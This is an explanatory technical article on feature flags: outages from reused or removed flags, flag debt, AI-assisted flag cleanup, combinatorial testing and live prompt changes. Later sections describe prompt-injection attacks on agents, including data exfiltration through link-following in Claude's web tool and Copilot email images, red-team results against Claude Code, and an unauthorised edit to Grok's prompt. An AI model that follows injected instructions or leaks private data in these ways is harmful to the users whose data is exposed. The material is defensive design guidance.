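On August 1, 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a reused flag activated code that the company had stopped using in 2003. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), gives the details.

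The old code, called Power Peg, belonged to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded so it could stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have kept trading indefinitely if anyone had used it.

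In July 2012 Knight was preparing to join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag to turn it on. The technician who installed the new code missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. The flag now had two meanings:

```
seven servers:  if order.flag == "yes": use_new_programme(order)
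eighth server:  if order.flag == "yes": use_power_peg(order)
```

In about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. Orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so those servers began running Power Peg too.

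Knight's flag arrived with each order rather than from a flag platform, but a platform could cause the same failure by sending one value to servers running different versions of a program. Knight could have avoided the problem by deleting Power Peg at any time in the previous nine years, or by giving the new flag a new name. The SEC noted that a simple second check of the installation could also have caught the missed server.

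Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but no software enforced it. Senior staff watched the total grow while the program kept trading. The refund shop would have the same weakness if it set a daily refund limit but only displayed the total on a dashboard. The router has to block further refunds when the agent reaches the limit.

### A removal that crashed iPhone apps

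Removing an old flag can also cause an outage. Developers build the Google Analytics for Firebase library into their apps to measure how people use them. The library fetches flags from Google's servers, and Google keeps some of these flags as kill switches in case a new feature has a bug.

On September 28, 2026, Google made a two-line change to delete a flag it no longer needed. Mourits and Kahn (2026), in *Google Analytics for Firebase iOS SDK outage on September 28, 2026*, explain that Google failed to remove a pointer to the flag. Google's analytics library didn't check for a flag with a missing name, so apps on iPhones and other Apple devices crashed when they fetched the new configuration. Google served that configuration for 2 hours and 11 minutes. Gangwar (2026), in *Thousands of iOS apps started crashing because of Google (wait, what?)*, reports that thousands of apps crashed, some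 more than 5,000 times as often as normal. Apps typically crashed once per user, after which the library went back to its previous configuration.

Google's tests had passed. The cleanup could have waited for weeks, but it went out as fast as an emergency shutoff because Google's system for delivering kill switches sent changes worldwide. The status dashboards stayed green throughout the outage because they mainly measured the health of Google's servers, and the crashes were on customers' phones.

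Google's engineers learned of the crashes within 20 minutes, partly from developers' bug reports. Few people would first suspect the removal of an unused flag, and the engineers needed another 77 minutes to trace the crashes to it. Restoring the old configuration everywhere took 36 more minutes. As in most of the outages described earlier, finding the cause took longer than fixing it.

Google promised to block removals that leave broken references, improve how it phases in configuration changes, and make the library ignore faulty flags. Google's *Firebase Apple SDK Release Notes* list related fixes in other parts of Firebase. But a fix to the library reaches a phone only after the developer releases a new version of the app and the user installs it, so Google will probably have to avoid sending faulty flags to old apps for years.

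### Removing a flag in the right order

If the shop retired `new-refund-form` by deleting it from the flag platform, the shop's program would still look it up. The lookup would fail, and the program would use the default written in its code. If that default is "off", as it usually is for a new feature, every customer would suddenly get the old form.

A safer order is:

1. Lock the flag at its final value, so that nobody can change it.
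2. Remove the lookup and the unused branch from the code.
3. Wait until every running copy of the program has the new code, and check the logs for any remaining lookups.
4. Delete the flag from the platform, starting with a few servers.
5. Keep the name on a list of retired names that nobody may reuse.

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines, uses a similar procedure. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) describes a flag that Kubernetes locked on in version 1.33 and scheduled for removal in version 1.36. Kubernetes releases a version about every three months, so users had roughly nine months to adjust.

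### How common are old flags?

Companies and open-source projects tend to add flags faster than they remove them. Tërnava searched the history of Kubernetes and of GitLab, a tool for software teams. Both projects intend their flags to be temporary.

| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
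| Time by which half of flags are gone | 734 days | 185 days |
| Flags older than any the project has ever removed | 8 | 25 |

The counts of added and removed flags are somewhat too high for Kubernetes, because reordering a list of flags was counted as removing and adding them. A typical flag lasts about six releases in both projects. The lifetimes are very different in days because the projects release at different rates, with GitLab releasing a version every month. Both lifetimes are much longer than the week or two that Hodgson suggested for most release flags.

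*Feature toggles* (Rahman, Querel and colleagues, 2016) studied 39 releases of Google's Chrome browser over five years. According to *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (2022), the study found that flags helped Chrome's developers release quickly but could create technical debt and extra maintenance. The problem remained in January 2024, when Baron (2024), in *RuntimeEnabledFeatures flags that we might be able to remove*, sent a spreadsheet of flags to developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Many of the flags listed had served their purpose. Baron explained that developers were creating more flags than before because they had become more careful about changes that might break websites.

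It is harder to show that old flags cause more bugs. *How the adoption of feature toggles correlates with branch merges and defects* (2020) found that open-source projects had more defects after they adopted flags, and suggested poorly controlled flag debt as one possible reason. But projects also tend to grow over time, and larger programs have more defects with or without flags.

At DoorDash, Chandratre and Datar counted 1,659 stale flags in May 2026, about 3% of more than 56,000. DoorDash calls a flag stale if nobody has changed it for 90 days, the code still refers to it, and nobody has retired it or put it on a list of exceptions. This definition excludes flags whose code is gone but whose names can still be reused, so the 3% is better read as the share of flags waiting for an engineer to clean up the code. DoorDash estimates that cleaning up each flag by hand takes one to two hours,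 and its staff create about 2,300 new flags every month.

### Automatic removal

Uber built a tool called Piranha to remove old flags from its code. Piranha replaces each lookup of a flag with the flag's final value, deletes the branch that can no longer run, and sends the change to the flag's author for approval. Between December 2017 and May 2019, it proposed removals for 1,381 flags, about 17% of Uber's total, and engineers accepted 65% of the changes without edits. InfoQ (2020) reports that 99.41% of the changes to code in Objective-C, a language for iPhone apps, passed Uber's automated tests, compared with 71.46% for Java.

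Piranha follows fixed rules, which limits the flags it can handle. The 2020 version skipped flags that hold numbers, so it couldn't have removed an old `refund.limit`. It also didn't suit DoorDash, where a flag's name, its lookup and the code that depends on it are usually in separate files.

DoorDash uses AI agents to remove old flags. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, finds the flag's current value on the company's flag platform and proposes the value to keep. After an engineer confirms it, another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, edits a separate copy of the code, runs the tests, and submits the change for review. An agent that read only the code could make the wrong behaviour permanent, because the default in the code may differ from the value customers get.

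Chandratre and Datar evaluated the system's 50 most recent removals as of April 14, 2026, all in programs written in the language Kotlin. They sorted the flags by difficulty after the fact:

| Difficulty | Flags | Accepted at once | Accepted after a revision | Engineer had to finish the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 18 | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Complex | 26 | 11 | 11 | 4 |
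| Total | 50 | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Engineers approved 45 of the 50 removals. The average removal took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79 in model usage, so clearing all 1,659 stale flags would cost about $8,000, plus the engineers' time to confirm values and review code. In the five failures, the agent removed most of the dead code but missed one or two links in a long chain of files. The paper's two breakdowns of the 14 revisions are inconsistent, but both attribute six to too little testing of the changed code.

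The researchers saw no bugs in the changed code, but 50 removals are too few to rule out occasional ones. If 5% of removals introduced a bug, a trial of 50 would have an 8% chance of showing none (0.95⁵⁰), and 1,659 removals would introduce about 83 bugs. The agents tried to remove each flag only once, at one company, so the success rate might differ elsewhere. The trial also tested changes to code, while Google's failure came from a change to the configuration that its servers sent out. A company that automates the code changes still needs to delete the flags themselves carefully.

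### Owners, expiry dates and caps

Automatic removal works only if somebody decides that a flag has served its purpose. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) identified 17 practices that companies use to manage flags, but didn't find enough evidence to call any of them a "best" practice.

*An Extended Model of Software Configuration* describes a study of code repositories which found that having an owner helps to shorten a flag's life. But during Uber's early growth it was hard to tell who owned a stale flag, and even a known author may have moved to another team or left the company. A team is therefore a better owner than a person. Owners also put off removing flags, so Uber added a program that reminds them about unfinished removals.

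A flag's expiry date can be a comment in the code, as in Kubernetes. Some teams enforce the date with a test that fails once it has passed, and a few prevent the program from starting. A failing test is hard to ignore, but it could block an urgent repair unrelated to the flag. Preventing startup is worse, because a forgotten date could cause an outage.

Some teams cap the number of flags, so anyone who wants to add one has to remove another first. Tërnava recommends this "one-in-one-out" rule for projects that gain five or more flags a month, though that threshold is based on only two projects. A cap may also tempt engineers who can't create a new flag to reuse an old one, and reusing a flag contributed to Knight's loss.

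### Old flags on an agent's tools

Knight and Google were running conventional software, so applying the lessons of their failures to AI agents is an inference. The inference is fairly safe because an agent's tools are also conventional software, and a tool router reads flags like any other program.

Suppose a storm delays thousands of the shop's parcels, and staff give the agent a bulk refund tool for the weekend. On Monday everyone is busy and nobody removes the tool, so the temporary grant becomes a standing permission. Months later, one mistaken call could refund 500 customers, as many as the agent normally refunds in 42 minutes.

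For a grant like this, the expiry date should turn the tool off instead of just reminding someone to do it:

```
function temporary_grant(name, session):
    if now() > expiry_date(name):
        return false
    return flag(name, session)
```

If the router stores the expiry date with its cached flags, the grant ends on time even when the flag platform is down. Restrictions and safeguards should not expire automatically, and their expiry dates should only prompt their owners to review them. If a ban on refunds to new accounts expired automatically, the agent could start paying thieves without anyone having decided to allow it.

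Turning the bulk tool off but leaving its code in place creates a risk like the one at Knight. Over the next year, programmers might move the check that prevents double payments into the ordinary refund tool without retesting the bulk tool, since nobody uses it. If somebody then turned the bulk tool back on by mistake, the agent could pay customers twice. In an ordinary app, an old feature often does nothing until a person finds the button for it, but an agent's program may add a newly enabled tool to the model's list at the start of the next conversation, and the model may call it within minutes. If the shop doesn't expect to need the bulk tool again, it should also delete the code.

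Cleanup can also remove a flag that the shop still needs. If refunds have worked well for a year, `tool.issue_refund` has been on for everyone and nobody has touched it, so by DoorDash's definition it is stale unless somebody has listed it as an exception. An automatic cleanup would replace the lookup with "on", and the shop would discover in its next emergency that its kill switch was gone. DoorDash reduces this risk by having an engineer confirm each removal, and Uber lets a flag's author reject one. The shop should mark its kill switches as permanent when it creates them and have the cleanup software skip them.

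## How many flag combinations are there, and which need testing?

Each on-off flag doubles the number of states a program can be in, so a program with n flags has 2ⁿ states. Deleting an old flag halves that number. The shop's agent has 12 tools with a flag each, which makes 4,096 states, not counting refund limits, prompts or models.

The Python version of Codex has far more flags. Wang and Sengupta count 30 flagged extensions, though their table names only 26. The flags control abilities such as fetching web pages, editing files, keeping memories and starting other agents. Thirty flags have about 1.07 billion combinations, and 26 have about 67 million. One of the researchers' benchmark runs, with 80 programming tasks, took about two hours, so repeating it for every combination of 30 flags would take about 245,000 years.

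Most of those states will never occur, but some unplanned ones will. The program has a "strict parity mode" that turns off all the extensions for fair comparisons with the original Codex, including `GUARDIAN`, the risk check that is normally on. Users can also set individual flags through environment variables or command-line options, which can produce a state that nobody has tried.

### Testing every pair

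Instead of testing every state, engineers can test every pair of flags in all four combinations: both on, both off, and each on without the other. Twelve flags form 66 pairs, so there are 264 combinations to cover (66 × 4). Each configuration covers 66 of them at once, which is why a few configurations are enough. A set of configurations that covers them all is a covering array. Here is one for four of the shop's flags:

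| Configuration | Refund tool | Fraud check | Daily limit | New refund form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off | On |
| 5 | On | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four on/off combinations. But the refund tool is never on while the fraud check and the daily limit are both off, so these five tests would miss a fault that occurs only when all three conditions hold.

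For 12 flags, seven configurations are enough to test every on/off combination of any two flags. The shop turns every flag off in the first configuration, then turns each flag on in four of the other six, using a different set of four for each flag. Any two of these sets share at least two configurations, so any two flags are on together at least twice. Because the sets differ, each flag is also sometimes on while the other is off. The first configuration covers the case where both are off.

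Six configurations would be too few. Katona, and separately Kleitman and Spencer, proved in 1973 how many on-off flags N configurations can cover:

```
most flags = C(N − 1, N/2 rounded up)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Six configurations cover at most C(5, 3) = 10 flags, and seven cover C(6, 4) = 15. The number of configurations grows very slowly:

| On-off flags | States | Pair combinations | Configurations needed |
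|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 180 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 264 | 7 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1,740 | 8 |

Flags with more than two values need more tests. *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing* (Kuhn, 2016) gives the example of nine Android phone settings with three to five values each, which have 172,800 combinations. In that example, 29 configurations cover every pair of values. For a number like `refund.limit`, the shop would first choose a few representative values, such as zero, 50 and missing.

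A covering array isn't weighted towards the states customers are most likely to encounter, so the shop should test those too. They are the live configuration and the 12 states that differ from it by one flag, since using a kill switch would put the agent in one of those 12. With the seven from the covering array, that makes at most 20 configurations. The shop has to run test conversations that use the tools in each one, because setting the flags alone tests very little.

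### How many conditions does a real failure need?

Testing pairs works well if most failures need only one or two conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, compared evidence from several kinds of software. In one study, researchers examined 342 medical device recalls, 109 of which had enough detail to count the conditions. Testing all pairs could have detected 97% of those faults, and the most complex needed four conditions. The 97% may be too high, because investigators probably find it harder to explain failures that need many conditions.

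Other software had more complicated faults. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. For the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, tests of all pairs found over 80% of certain planning bugs but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface. Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and again found no failure that needed more than six conditions.

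Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that pair testing can detect 50% to 97% of faults, depending on the study. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, says that testing pairs alone is not enough and recommends covering groups of four to six where strong assurance is needed.

Testing every pair of settings can still miss failures, as two of Kuhn's examples show. When browsers were tested on how they handle events such as mouse clicks, 702 tests covering all pairs found 27 failures, while 1,818 tests covering all groups of four found 72, including every failure that the original 36,626 tests had found. In a network simulator, 28 tests covering all pairs found no settings that made the network freeze, while 752 tests covering all groups of four found 14.

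Covering groups of three on-off flags still takes few tests. According to Kuhn, 13 tests cover every combination of settings for any three of ten flags. For 30 flags, the number in the Codex port, 33 tests are enough, and the first 18 cover about 95% of the three-flag combinations. The shop could test pairs across all its flags and larger groups among the few that affect money.

These studies counted inputs as well as settings, so testing combinations of flags on ordinary requests isn't enough. Google's June 2025 outage required both new code and a policy with blank fields, and only the code could have been behind a flag. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the method is also weaker when a failure depends on the order of events. That matters for an agent because the model chooses the order of its tool calls. Engineers can use a script to call the tools directly in different orders. Six events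 have 720 possible orders, but ten sequences can include every ordering of any three of the events.

### Flag dependencies in Microsoft Office

Engineers could test less if they knew which flags affect each other. Schröder, Kevic and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Feature Flag Interdependencies in Microsoft Office*, looked for such links among about 12,000 active flags. They were interested in cases where one flag's value determines whether the program looks up another:

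```
if flag("new-design") and flag("dark-mode"):
    reduce_brightness()
```

If `new-design` is off, the program never looks up `dark-mode`. The two lookups can be in different files or programming languages, so finding these links by reading the code is slow. The researchers instead used logs from Office, which recorded about 2.5 million flag lookups a day from some 80,000 sessions. For a week, they collected pairs of lookups that occurred within a millionth of a second of each other.

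Many of those pairs were coincidences. To find the real links, the researchers calculated how far each pair departed from a perfect dependency, in which the program looks up B every time A is on and never when A is off:

```
error = [ (1 − P(B looked up | A on)) + P(B looked up | A off)
        + (1 − P(A on | B looked up)) + P(A off | B looked up) ] ÷ 4
```

They also did the calculation with "on" and "off" swapped. In one real case, the program looked up B about 90% of the times that A was off and almost never when A was on. About 90% of B's lookups also followed A being off. The swapped error was therefore (0.1 + 0 + 0.1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.05, which is strong evidence of a link between A and B.

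The logs contained 5.9 million pairs that occurred close together. Only 593, involving 612 flags, had an error of 0.25 or less. The researchers compared 62 of these with the source code and confirmed 56, or 90%. The links formed 146 separate clusters. More than half contained only two flags, but one contained 102, most of them dependent on a single parent.

Hodgson argued that most flags don't interact, and Schröder and colleagues present Office as a counterexample. Their results partly support both views. Only about 5% of the flags in the logs had a likely link to another flag, but that was still hundreds of flags, and the researchers couldn't tell how many links they had missed. They also estimate that 12,000 flags have about 72 million combinations, but that is the number of pairs. The number of possible states for 12,000 on/off flags is 2^12,000, which has 3,613 digits.

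The study is particularly useful for kill switches, because an engineer who turns off a parent flag may disable much more than intended, and a list of its dependents would help prevent that. But the method finds only flags that control whether the program looks up other flags. An agent's router might look up `tool.read_customer_record` and `tool.send_email` independently, minutes apart, so logs like these wouldn't reveal a connection between them even if the two tools were dangerous together.

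### Why staged rollouts are slow to reveal joint faults

A staged rollout tests each new flag on a few customers, and even fewer get two new flags together. Suppose the shop gives the refund tool to 5% of customers while another flag lets 5% pay in their own currency. As with the earlier pair of 5% rollouts, only 0.25% of customers get both. About 43 of the refund group's 864 daily refunds therefore go to customers who also have the currency flag.

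Suppose the agent usually gets 2% of refunds wrong, but gets 10% wrong when both flags are on because it sometimes uses the wrong currency. The refund group would have about 21 mistakes a day instead of 17, which could easily be chance. Among the 43 refunds with both flags on, the shop would expect about four mistakes instead of one, and chance alone would produce four or more only about 1% of the time. So the shop should record the value of both flags for every refund and check the overlap separately.

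The overlap grows much faster than either group:

| Share of customers with each flag | Refunds a day with the refund tool | Refunds a day with both flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 864 | 43 |
| 25% | 4,320 | 1,080 |
| 50% | 8,640 | 4,320 |
| 100% | 17,280 | 17,280 |

Raising both flags from 5% to 25% makes each group five times as large but the overlap 25 times as large. Once both flags reach everyone, the agent makes 1,728 mistakes a day. With three flags at 5%, only about two refunds a day would involve all three.

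The simplest solution is to finish one rollout before starting the next. The next section describes problems that overlapping changes caused at Anthropic in spring 2026. If the shop can't wait, it can turn on both flags for the same small group of customers, but it also needs groups with only one of the flags on to tell which flag caused a fault.

### Tools that are safe alone and dangerous together

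The faults so far have been bugs, but two of an agent's tools can be dangerous together even when both work as designed, because the model can carry information from one to the other. An attacker may exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The model may then follow them as if they came from its user.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three abilities that together let an attacker steal data:

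- The agent can read private data.
- It reads content that an attacker could have written.
- It can send information out.

The refund shop's agent has the second ability from the start, because anyone can write to it. Suppose one team turns on a tool for reading customers' records, and months later another team turns on a tool for sending email. An attacker could then write to the agent and ask it to email back other customers' addresses. A reviewer who saw only one of the two flags would have had little reason to object. A canary test wouldn't catch the problem either, because both tools work without errors.

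Most of the shop's 4,096 states could have this problem. Say four of its 12 tools read private data, two can send data out, and six do neither. The dangerous states have at least one tool on from each of the first two groups:

```
(2⁴ − 1) × (2² − 1) × 2⁶ = 15 × 3 × 64 = 2,880
```

That is 70% of all states. A covering array would include some of these states, but its tests would pass unless they included an attack.

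Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea to agents that can do damage without stealing data. Under this rule, an agent should be able to do at most two of these things in any session: process untrustworthy input, reach sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. If the agent needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or the company must have another reliable way to check them.

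The refund agent has all three, since it reads strangers' messages, reaches the payment system and sends money. Paying refunds below `refund.limit` without human approval therefore breaks the rule unless something else reliably checks each refund. Ordinary code could confirm that the order belongs to the signed-in customer, that it hasn't already been refunded, and that the money is going back to the original card. An attacker could still talk the agent into an undeserved refund, but only on their own order.

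### Objections to the Rule of Two

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) called the rule the best practical advice available, but objected to a diagram that marked every combination of two properties as "safe", because an agent that reads untrustworthy input and can change things may do harm even without private data. One of Meta's researchers replied that the "sensitive systems" property covers any system that matters, so an agent without it could change things only in a place like an isolated test environment. Meta still changed the label to "lower risk". It also warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's ordinary mistakes.

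A more serious weakness is that the rule relies on human approval. Willison (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. If the shop's staff approved held refunds as readily as those testers, human approval would add little protection.

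Models have also become much harder to trick, which weakens the case for giving up useful combinations of tools. In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs tried 720 prompt injection attacks on Claude Code in auto mode, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be consistent with a success rate of 0.4%, and at that rate an attacker who tried 500 times would have more than an 85% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison also doubts that auto mode could stop an attack whose instructions look like a normal step, such as installing a software package that turns out to be malicious. A fixed rule is still justified for a tool that can send out every customer's address, even if it blocks some useful combinations.

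### A rule for the whole set of flags

To catch dangerous combinations, software has to check the flags together. Unleash, a flag platform, can enforce that two features are never on at once, before the program sees either value. The shop could ban the combination of customer records and email this way, but it would need a new ban for every dangerous pair. It would be easier to label each tool with its properties and write one rule about the labels:

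```
properties = {
    "read_customer_record": ["private"],
    "read_web_page":        ["untrusted", "outward"],
    "send_email":           ["outward"] }

function allowed(tools_on):
    found = ["untrusted"]              # customers write to the agent
    for tool in tools_on:
        found = found + properties[tool]
    return not (found has "untrusted", "private" and "outward")
```

The program should run this check for each session, because separate rollouts can give a few customers both tools even when neither flag's rules mention the other. A check when somebody saves a flag can warn about a possible overlap, but rejecting every possible overlap would block some harmless rollouts.

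This rule is strict, since it forbids the agent from having both tools even if it never uses them together. The router could instead keep track of what has happened in the session:

```
function route(call, session):
    if not flag("tool." + call.name, session):
        return refuse(call)
    session.seen.add(properties[call.name])
    if properties[call.name] has "outward"
       and session.seen has "untrusted" and "private":
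        return hold_for_human(call)
    return run(call)
```

The agent can then send emails without approval until it reads a customer's record, after which a person has to approve each one. Meta describes a similar one-way switch, in which an agent browses the internet first and loses the ability to communicate once it opens internal systems. The shop would exempt refunds that pass the order and card checks, because otherwise its staff would have to approve 12 a minute.

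Either version depends on correct labels, which can be hard to get right because tools that seem harmless can send data out. For example, an agent that reads web pages can leak information through the addresses it requests. Willison recounts how Ayush Paul exploited this in Claude's web tool, which was allowed to follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name, city and employer by choosing links. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. In Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent could email its own user without approval, and opening such an email could load images that sent data to an attacker.

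A session's record also has to follow any information that leaves the session. Several of the Codex port's flags control memory, and an agent with memory can bring private data or an attacker's instructions into a new conversation. If the router started that conversation with an empty record, it would treat the agent as safe when it wasn't. The shop should either store the labels with each memory or assume that any session with memory has already seen private and untrusted content.

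A single switch can also remove one property from all the tools at once. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the outgoing network requests that an attacker could use to steal data. It doesn't stop malicious instructions from reaching the model, so those instructions can still make an answer wrong. Willison approves of the mode because its limits don't rely on a model's judgment.

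### Why one run of each configuration isn't enough

One test of a configuration is often enough for ordinary code, which usually gives the same result each time, but a model may act differently on each run. Wang and Sengupta ran the original Codex and the Python port on the same 80 terminal tasks with the same model. Both versions solved 25 of the tasks, only the original solved another 13, and only the port solved another nine. The researchers attribute the differences partly to the model's varying output and partly to small differences in the environment. One run per task was not enough to show which tasks the port made harder.

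If an agent misuses a tool in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing this at least once in k independent runs is:

```
P(seen at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
```

When p is 5%, a single run will probably miss the problem, and 59 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it. The shop's seven configurations would therefore need 413 test conversations. When p is 1%, the shop needs 299 runs of each configuration, or 2,093 in total. Testing all 4,096 states 59 times each would take 241,664 conversations.

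The shop can avoid many of those runs by testing the router separately from the model. The router should always make the same decision given the same flags, session record and tool call, so a script can test it in all 4,096 states without running the model. The shop can then use the repeated conversations to test what only the model decides, such as whether it offers a refund when it shouldn't.

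## What goes wrong when system prompts and model routing are changed live?

The refund shop's program sends the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, with every request. When the shop edits the prompt, the new text takes effect at the next request in every conversation. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, don't have to change. Fortune (2025) quotes the programmer Lucas Hansen making this point about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, whose answers shifted soon after xAI edited its prompt.

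Model routing is software that picks which model answers a request, or how much effort the model puts in. Effort is a setting for how long the model reasons before it replies. A simple routing rule might be:

```
if looks_difficult(request):
    answer = ask("large-model", effort = "high")
else:
    answer = ask("small-model", effort = "low")
```

Model routing works like feature targeting, except that it assigns models instead of features. If someone changes what counts as a difficult request, thousands of customers may get a different model under the same product name.

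### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Went live | Reversed or fixed | Days live | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | 34 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
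| Past reasoning cleared from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 | 15 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | 4 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Each change reached different users at different times. The second didn't affect users who never left a session idle, and for several days in April none of the three was active. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

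Anthropic lowered the default effort on purpose, because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could raise the level, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most stayed on medium. Anthropic had misjudged which option users would prefer. InfoQ (2026) counts the lower default among the problems Anthropic's tests failed to catch, which seems a little unfair, since the tests did show the drop in intelligence.

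The second change contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that Claude can see why it made each edit and tool call. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, because the prompt cache had expired by then and resending everything would be expensive. Instead, the program did this:

```
intended:  after an idle hour, clear old reasoning once
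actual:    after an idle hour, clear old reasoning at every later turn
```

Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasoning. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Repeatedly clearing that record also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits so quickly.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives some idea of how much this kind of setting can matter. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. In its official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action, and its oldest messages once the conversation grew long. It scored 13.3%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the history instead of cutting it, the model scored 38.3% with about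 a sixth of the output. Claude Code's users may have lost much less, because programming is different from puzzle games.

Two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic and involved how messages queue on the server. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. Their tests used a different combination of settings from the one behind the complaints. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug had already passed human and automated reviews, as well as several kinds of automated test. Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty change along with the surrounding code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug while Opus 4.6 did not.

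Customers also did some of the investigating. *Mystery solved* (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, of 6,852 Claude Code session files and more than 234,000 tool calls.

### A 3% drop that weeks of testing missed

Anthropic added the length limit to the system prompt because Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot. The instruction was to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of tests and ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

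It takes a lot of runs to detect so small a drop. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its test tasks with the old prompt and 67% with the new one. If the company runs each prompt 100 times, chance alone will often move the difference by six or seven percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs:

```
runs of each prompt = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 0.03²
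                    ≈ 3,750
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Giving both prompts the same tasks usually reduces the number of runs needed, because some tasks are harder than others. But if the length limit only hurts a type of work that the tests leave out, no number of runs will reveal the damage.

Anthropic says the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. An ablation can detect this interaction because it removes one line from the full prompt and leaves the rest in place. Testing the new line on its own could have missed it.

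Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every model for each change to Claude Code's prompt, and continues the ablations. More of its staff will use exactly the version that customers have. Any change that might make Claude less capable will go through a waiting period and a gradual rollout. The waiting period should help with faults like the reasoning bug, which appeared only after a session had sat idle. Anthropic has told its engineers to apply model-specific changes only to the model they are meant for. Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 would then have avoided the length limit, but users of Opus 4.7 would still have had it.

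The three changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not the API. A shop that built its agent on the toolkit could have had worse conversations without changing anything. To catch this, a shop can run the same few hundred test conversations every night and watch for a trend, though a 3% drop would take weeks to show up.

### Who can edit Grok's instructions?

xAI's trouble in May 2025 began with somebody who shouldn't have been able to change the prompt at all. Grok answers users' posts on the social network X, and on May 14 it started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions on unrelated subjects. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed xAI's review process for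 prompts, so that process evidently relied on people choosing to follow it. xAI didn't name the person or explain how they had done it. It promised to block unreviewed edits, publish Grok's prompts, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

Unwanted instructions entered Grok's prompt by another route at about 11 p.m. on July 7, when xAI updated some code that runs before Grok receives a post. The update added a set of old instructions, and the next day Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. Staff noticed the bad replies in the morning, and xAI turned off Grok's replies on X after the update had been live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation.

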